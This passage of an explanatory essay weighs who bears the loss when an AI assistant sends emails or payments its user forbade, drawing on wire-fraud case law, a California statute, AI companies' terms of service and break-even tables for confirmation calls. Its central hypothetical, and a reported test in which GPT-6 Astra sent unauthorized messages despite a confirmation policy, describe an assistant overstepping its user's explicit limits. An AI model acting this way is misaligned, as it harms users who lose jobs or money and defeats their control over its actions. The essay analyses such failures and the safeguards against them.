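| Dana | Whether she wants to resign, and what she told the assistant | Choose an assistant that can't send, or require approval for every email | She can't inspect the model and may not see a message before it goes |
| The assistant's developer | Her instruction, the message, and how often the product fails for other users | Hold messages for approval in software outside the model | It may not know which emails will have serious effects |
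| Gmail or a payment platform | Which program is using a token | Offer narrower permissions or delay sending | It hasn't seen her instruction and can't easily recognise clicks in her browser |
| The recipient | What it is about to do and how hard that is to reverse | Telephone Dana, or wait | It may not know that she uses an assistant |

The developer is best placed to fix an assistant that ignores "do not send", because one change protects all of the assistant's users. Google could protect many more people by adding a Gmail permission for drafting without sending, but this would protect them only from assistants that access Gmail with tokens.

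When a message is rare and serious, the recipient can probably prevent the loss most cheaply. Suppose Dana's assistant sends 20 emails each working day and she spends 30 seconds checking each one. That takes about 40 hours a year, or $1,200 if her time is worth $30 an hour. Her checking would also catch other mistakes, but a personnel officer could confirm a resignation with her in a few minutes, and would need to do so only once in several years.

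### Payments made on a hacker's instructions

US courts make a similar comparison when a thief uses a company's email to redirect a payment. In *Beau Townsend Ford Lincoln v. Don Hinds Ford* (2018), one Ford dealer sold 20 Explorers to another for about $736,225. A hacker had broken into the email account of the seller's sales manager and set up rules that hid the buyer's messages from the manager. The hacker used the manager's real address to tell the buyer to wire the price to an account in Texas. The buyer paid and collected the cars, and the hacker emptied the account.

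The trial judge ordered the buyer to pay again because the seller had never received the money. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed and ordered a trial on which dealer "was in the best position to prevent the fraud". It suggested that the trial court might divide the loss according to how much each dealer's carelessness had contributed to it.

The Sixth Circuit drew on two earlier cases. In one, a truck buyer lost $570,000 because it had received conflicting payment instructions and hadn't asked which were right. In the other, a plaintiff lost a $63,000 settlement because the plaintiff's lawyer knew someone was trying to divert the money and didn't warn the other side.

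In several later cases, the payer lost because it hadn't telephoned. In *Schultz Excavating & Asphalt v. Smyrna Ready Mix Concrete, LLC* (2025), a concrete supplier posted cheques for $267,658.50 to a fraudster in Florida instead of to a contractor in Michigan. The contractor had shared passwords and used a Yahoo account, but nobody proved that this had let the fraudster in. The Sixth Circuit upheld a decision leaving the supplier with the whole loss. The trial judge had described phoning as "a very, very simple fix", and an earlier incident gives that view some support. Two months before the fraudster wrote to the supplier, someone had tried the same trick on the contractor, whose bookkeeper phoned the supplier and learned that the email was fake.

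The payer also lost on appeal in *Yangtze Railroad Fasteners International USA Inc. v. Ohio Valley Trackwork Inc.* (Ohio Court of Appeals, 2026). Emails from the seller's real address had told a customer to pay "Lucille A. Tierney" at a bank in New Mexico, although the seller was in Maryland and the customer had never heard of her. The court held that the customer should at least have called, even if the seller's poor security had made the fraud possible. It left open whether Ohio should place such losses on the party best able to discover the fraud, but Abshier, a lawyer at Reminger, reads the decision as a strong signal that Ohio courts may do so.

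A call helps only if it reaches the right person. Wernick (2025), in *Risk Allocation in Fraudulent Funds Transfers to Cybercriminals*, describes a California case in which defendants had to pay a $475,000 settlement again after their lawyers wired the money to an imposter. According to Proskauer's *California Court Holds Defendants Liable for Fraudulent Wire Transfer*, the lawyers had spoken by telephone, but to the imposter's associate. Wernick advises calling a known person at a known number.

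Harrison and Marshall's *Business Email Compromise Fraud* describes courts as split over which test to use. Andrews Myers' *Wire Fraud in Commercial Payments* says that a Texas appeals court placed the loss on the party "most at fault". Under that test, an employer that had done nothing wrong might not have to bear the loss, even if it could have prevented it more cheaply than anyone else.

### When the sender is the user's own assistant

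Much of this reasoning applies to Dana's resignation, because her employer could easily have called her. But the payers who lost had usually overlooked something odd, such as a new payee or a distant bank. The only unusual thing about Dana's email was that she appeared to be resigning. A court would have to decide that a resignation is serious enough to justify a call even when nothing else about the email is odd.

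In one respect Dana is worse off than the victim of a hacker, because her part in the loss would be easier to prove. The contractor's weak security didn't count against the contractor because nobody could show that it had contributed to the loss. Dana's assistant could send email because she had connected it to her account, and the assistant's records would prove that she had. If the assistant had sent emails without permission before, her employer could also compare her to the lawyer who knew about a danger and didn't warn the other side.

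The Sixth Circuit also considered estoppel, and cited a 1945 Ohio case about a parking lot. The lot was closed one day because the company had no attendant, and a 17-year-old boy posed as one, took a customer's keys and crashed her car. The Ohio court held that if the customer had taken reasonable care, the company could be liable for failing to secure the lot, even though it didn't know the boy was there. Dana's employer could argue that she did more than fail to secure her account, since she gave the assistant access to it herself. Later Ohio decisions conflict on whether carelessness alone is enough for estoppel.

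Dividing the loss would also be harder, because a court can split $736,225 between two car dealers but can't split Dana's job. It could let her keep the job and divide the wasted recruitment costs between her and the employer.

When a hacker disappears with the money, a court has to decide which of two victims, the account holder or the institution, bears the loss. If an AI assistant sent the message, the court can also find its developer, which may have been able to prevent the loss more cheaply than either victim.

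### Claims against the developer

California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, in force since January 2026, bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the plaintiff's harm. Assemblywoman Maggy Krell wrote the bill, AB 316. In *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), she cited cases in which AI had coaxed children into self-harm or suicide.

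The law makes only a modest difference to Dana's claim. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) found no defendant who had used this defence successfully, and noted that plaintiffs must still prove every part of their case. Two business groups feared that the bill would also exclude relevant evidence about an AI system. The final text lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault, so a developer could still argue that Dana had been careless.

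Dana "used" an AI system, so the law applies to her too. If her employer sued her for its recruitment costs, she couldn't defend herself by saying that the assistant acted on its own, but she could blame its developer for designing it poorly. She could probably still argue that she never resigned, because she would be denying that she performed a legal act rather than excusing a harm.

Frankfurt Kurnit suggests several claims someone in Dana's position could bring against the developer. She could argue that the assistant was defective because it didn't require a person's approval for high-stakes actions. She would have to show that a safer design was feasible, and competing products that hold every email for approval would help her show this. She could also claim that the developer failed to warn her of the risk or tested the assistant carelessly. The firm expects the standard of care to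 change quickly, so courts may later treat a design that seems reasonable now as negligent.

These claims face a serious obstacle because Dana lost a job, some savings and an appeal, while US product liability law mainly compensates people for injuries and damage to property other than the product itself. Courts often refuse to extend it or negligence law to purely financial losses. The European Union's new product liability directive covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, but it doesn't compensate purely financial losses either. Dana's contract with the developer may therefore matter more than product law.

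### What the terms of service provide

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, make users responsible for actions the company's agents take "on your behalf". Users must provide suitable oversight, including reviewing the agents' communications, and must promptly report payment errors to their bank. The bank may then reply that the customer gave the agent access.

Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) make the user responsible for "all Actions" and warn that actions may not "operate as you intended". They limit the company's liability to $100 or the last six months' fees, whichever is greater. A customer who pays $20 a month could therefore recover no more than $120 of a $40,000 loss from the company.

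Loyal Agents, a project that wants suppliers to accept duties of care and loyalty to their users, compared the consumer terms for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April 2026. All four left the risk of the assistant's actions with the user, and a paid subscription made little difference. Office Watch reports that Microsoft's terms also make customers responsible for any action Copilot takes.

Neither OpenAI's clause nor Anthropic's deals separately with an action the user had forbidden. Dana could argue that an assistant doesn't act "on her behalf" when it sends an email she told it not to send. That argument would be harder to make against Anthropic because it warns about unintended actions.

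Dana's employer never agreed to these terms, so the liability cap wouldn't limit the employer's claim against Anthropic. But the terms also require users to cover claims against Anthropic that arise from their use of its services. If a court enforced that clause, Dana might have to pay for her employer's successful claim. Anthropic acknowledges that some jurisdictions don't allow all of its disclaimers and limits.

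A developer could defend such terms by pointing out that users get a cheaper product and can choose one that asks before acting. This defense is fair when a user has turned off an approval step. It is weaker when the assistant disobeys a clear instruction, because only the developer can improve the model, and a $120 liability gives the developer little financial reason to do so.

### When a phone call pays for itself

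A recipient's call is worth making if it costs less than the average loss it prevents. A call breaks even when the error rate equals its cost divided by the loss it prevents per error, which is the size of the loss multiplied by the share of errors that calls catch. All the inputs in this table are assumptions.

| | Resignation | $40,000 transfer | $200 transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed cost of a call | $15 | $15 | $15 |
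| Assumed loss from an error | $20,000 | $30,000 | $150 |
| Assumed share of errors a call catches | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Average loss prevented per error | $16,000 | $24,000 | $120 |
| Error rate at which a call breaks even | 1 in 1,067 | 1 in 1,600 | 1 in 8 |

The loss from a resignation includes Dana's lost wages and her employer's costs. The table's figures for transfers are based on the assumption that the bank gets back a quarter of the money.

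If one resignation in 1,000 were unwanted, calling to confirm 10,000 resignations would cost $150,000 and prevent about $160,000 in losses, so the calls would barely pay for themselves. They would prevent $1.6 million in losses if the rate were one in 100, and only $16,000 if it were one in 10,000. Calls to confirm $200 transfers would cost more than they saved unless agents were extraordinarily unreliable.

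Nobody has published the real error rates. If agents sent a tenth of all resignations and every other resignation was genuine, calling to confirm each one would break even once about one in 107 of the agents' resignations was wrong. In OpenAI's deliberately difficult tests, GPT-6 Astra sent unauthorized messages slightly more often than that, even with a confirmation policy. Calls would also catch resignations sent by thieves or in anger, so they could be worthwhile even if agents made fewer errors.

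The calculation changes if the employer considers only its own costs. Suppose that $15,000 of the loss falls on Dana and $5,000 on her employer. The employer then saves money by calling only if more than one resignation in 267 is unwanted. At one in 500, calling would save the two of them money overall, but the employer has no financial reason to do it. It would have a reason if the law made it bear the whole loss whenever it hadn't called.

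### What can be undone

Dana's resignation is easy to undo until her employer has relied on it. The rule for US federal agencies reflects this. An employee can ask to withdraw a resignation before it takes effect, and the agency can refuse only for a valid reason, such as having committed to hire a replacement. Wanting to avoid disciplinary proceedings is not a valid reason. Private employers usually have no such duty. Once Dana's employer has promised her post to someone else, it can take her back only by breaking that promise or paying two people.

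The Sixth Circuit faced a similar problem with the Explorers. It thought undoing the sale would be "impractical at best" because the cars had lost value and the buyer might already have resold them to innocent customers.

Money can become unrecoverable much faster. Under Article 4A, a customer can cancel a wire if her bank has a reasonable chance to act before it accepts the order. After that, she generally needs the bank's agreement, and by then the payee may have emptied the account. Payments on the main US instant systems, FedNow and RTP, are final within seconds. The sender's bank can ask for the money back, but the payee may refuse.

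Some benefits programmes let people undo a mistake. Under US Social Security rules, a person who withdraws an application for benefits can cancel the withdrawal within 60 days of the notice approving it. The agency can also accept a late appeal for good cause, though it isn't clear whether an AI assistant acting against instructions would qualify. An agency with such powers can process a withdrawal at once and correct mistakes later. An agency that lacks them should confirm the withdrawal before closing the file.

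Some messages have effects that no institution can reverse. Vogel contrasts a mistaken purchase, which a shop may refund, with an intimate disclosure, which nobody can take back.

### Waiting periods and provisional acceptance

An institution can delay the step that would be hard to undo instead of trying to identify the sender. Dana's employer could acknowledge her resignation, start her notice period that day, and wait two working days before offering her job to anyone. An institution can also accept a message provisionally. The benefits agency could mark the appeal as withdrawn but restore it if Dana asked within 30 days.

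US law generally gives employees aged 40 or over seven days to change their minds after they sign away age-discrimination claims in return for severance pay, and the agreement takes effect only afterwards. UK banks may hold a payment for up to four business days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud, but that power wouldn't cover a payment merely because an AI assistant had disobeyed its user in making it.

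A wait only helps if the account holder learns about the message in time. In *Beau Townsend*, the dealers discovered the fraud eight days after the first wire. In *Yangtze*, discovery took more than two weeks. In *Schultz*, it took about two months and happened only when one of the supplier's employees delivered a holiday gift to the contractor. A two-day hold would have expired in all three cases. The recipient therefore has to notify Dana through a channel her assistant can't use.

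If the recipient is going to contact Dana anyway, it could ask her to confirm that she wants to leave. This differs from a waiting period in what happens if she doesn't answer. She would keep her job, though an employee who really wants to leave would have to take an extra step. A waiting period avoids that step, but Dana could lose her job if she was in hospital and missed the notice.

Waiting can also harm people who need speed. A home buyer whose deposit arrives two days late may lose the house, and an employee escaping harassment may need to leave today. If one large transfer in 1,600 is an error, a bank that holds them all delays 1,599 wanted transfers to catch one error. Using the table's figures, and assuming holds catch as many errors as calls do, holding every large transfer is worthwhile only if the delay costs those customers less than about $15 each on average. Some customers,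 such as someone moving savings between her own accounts, might not mind the delay.

Institutions could let people skip the wait by confirming in person or by phone, or in some other way if they can't easily do either.

Provisional acceptance suits the benefits agency best, because it can easily restore an appeal and needn't delay anyone who wants to withdraw. It suits payments much less well, because a seller who might have to return the money at any time in the next 30 days would be reluctant to hand over the goods.
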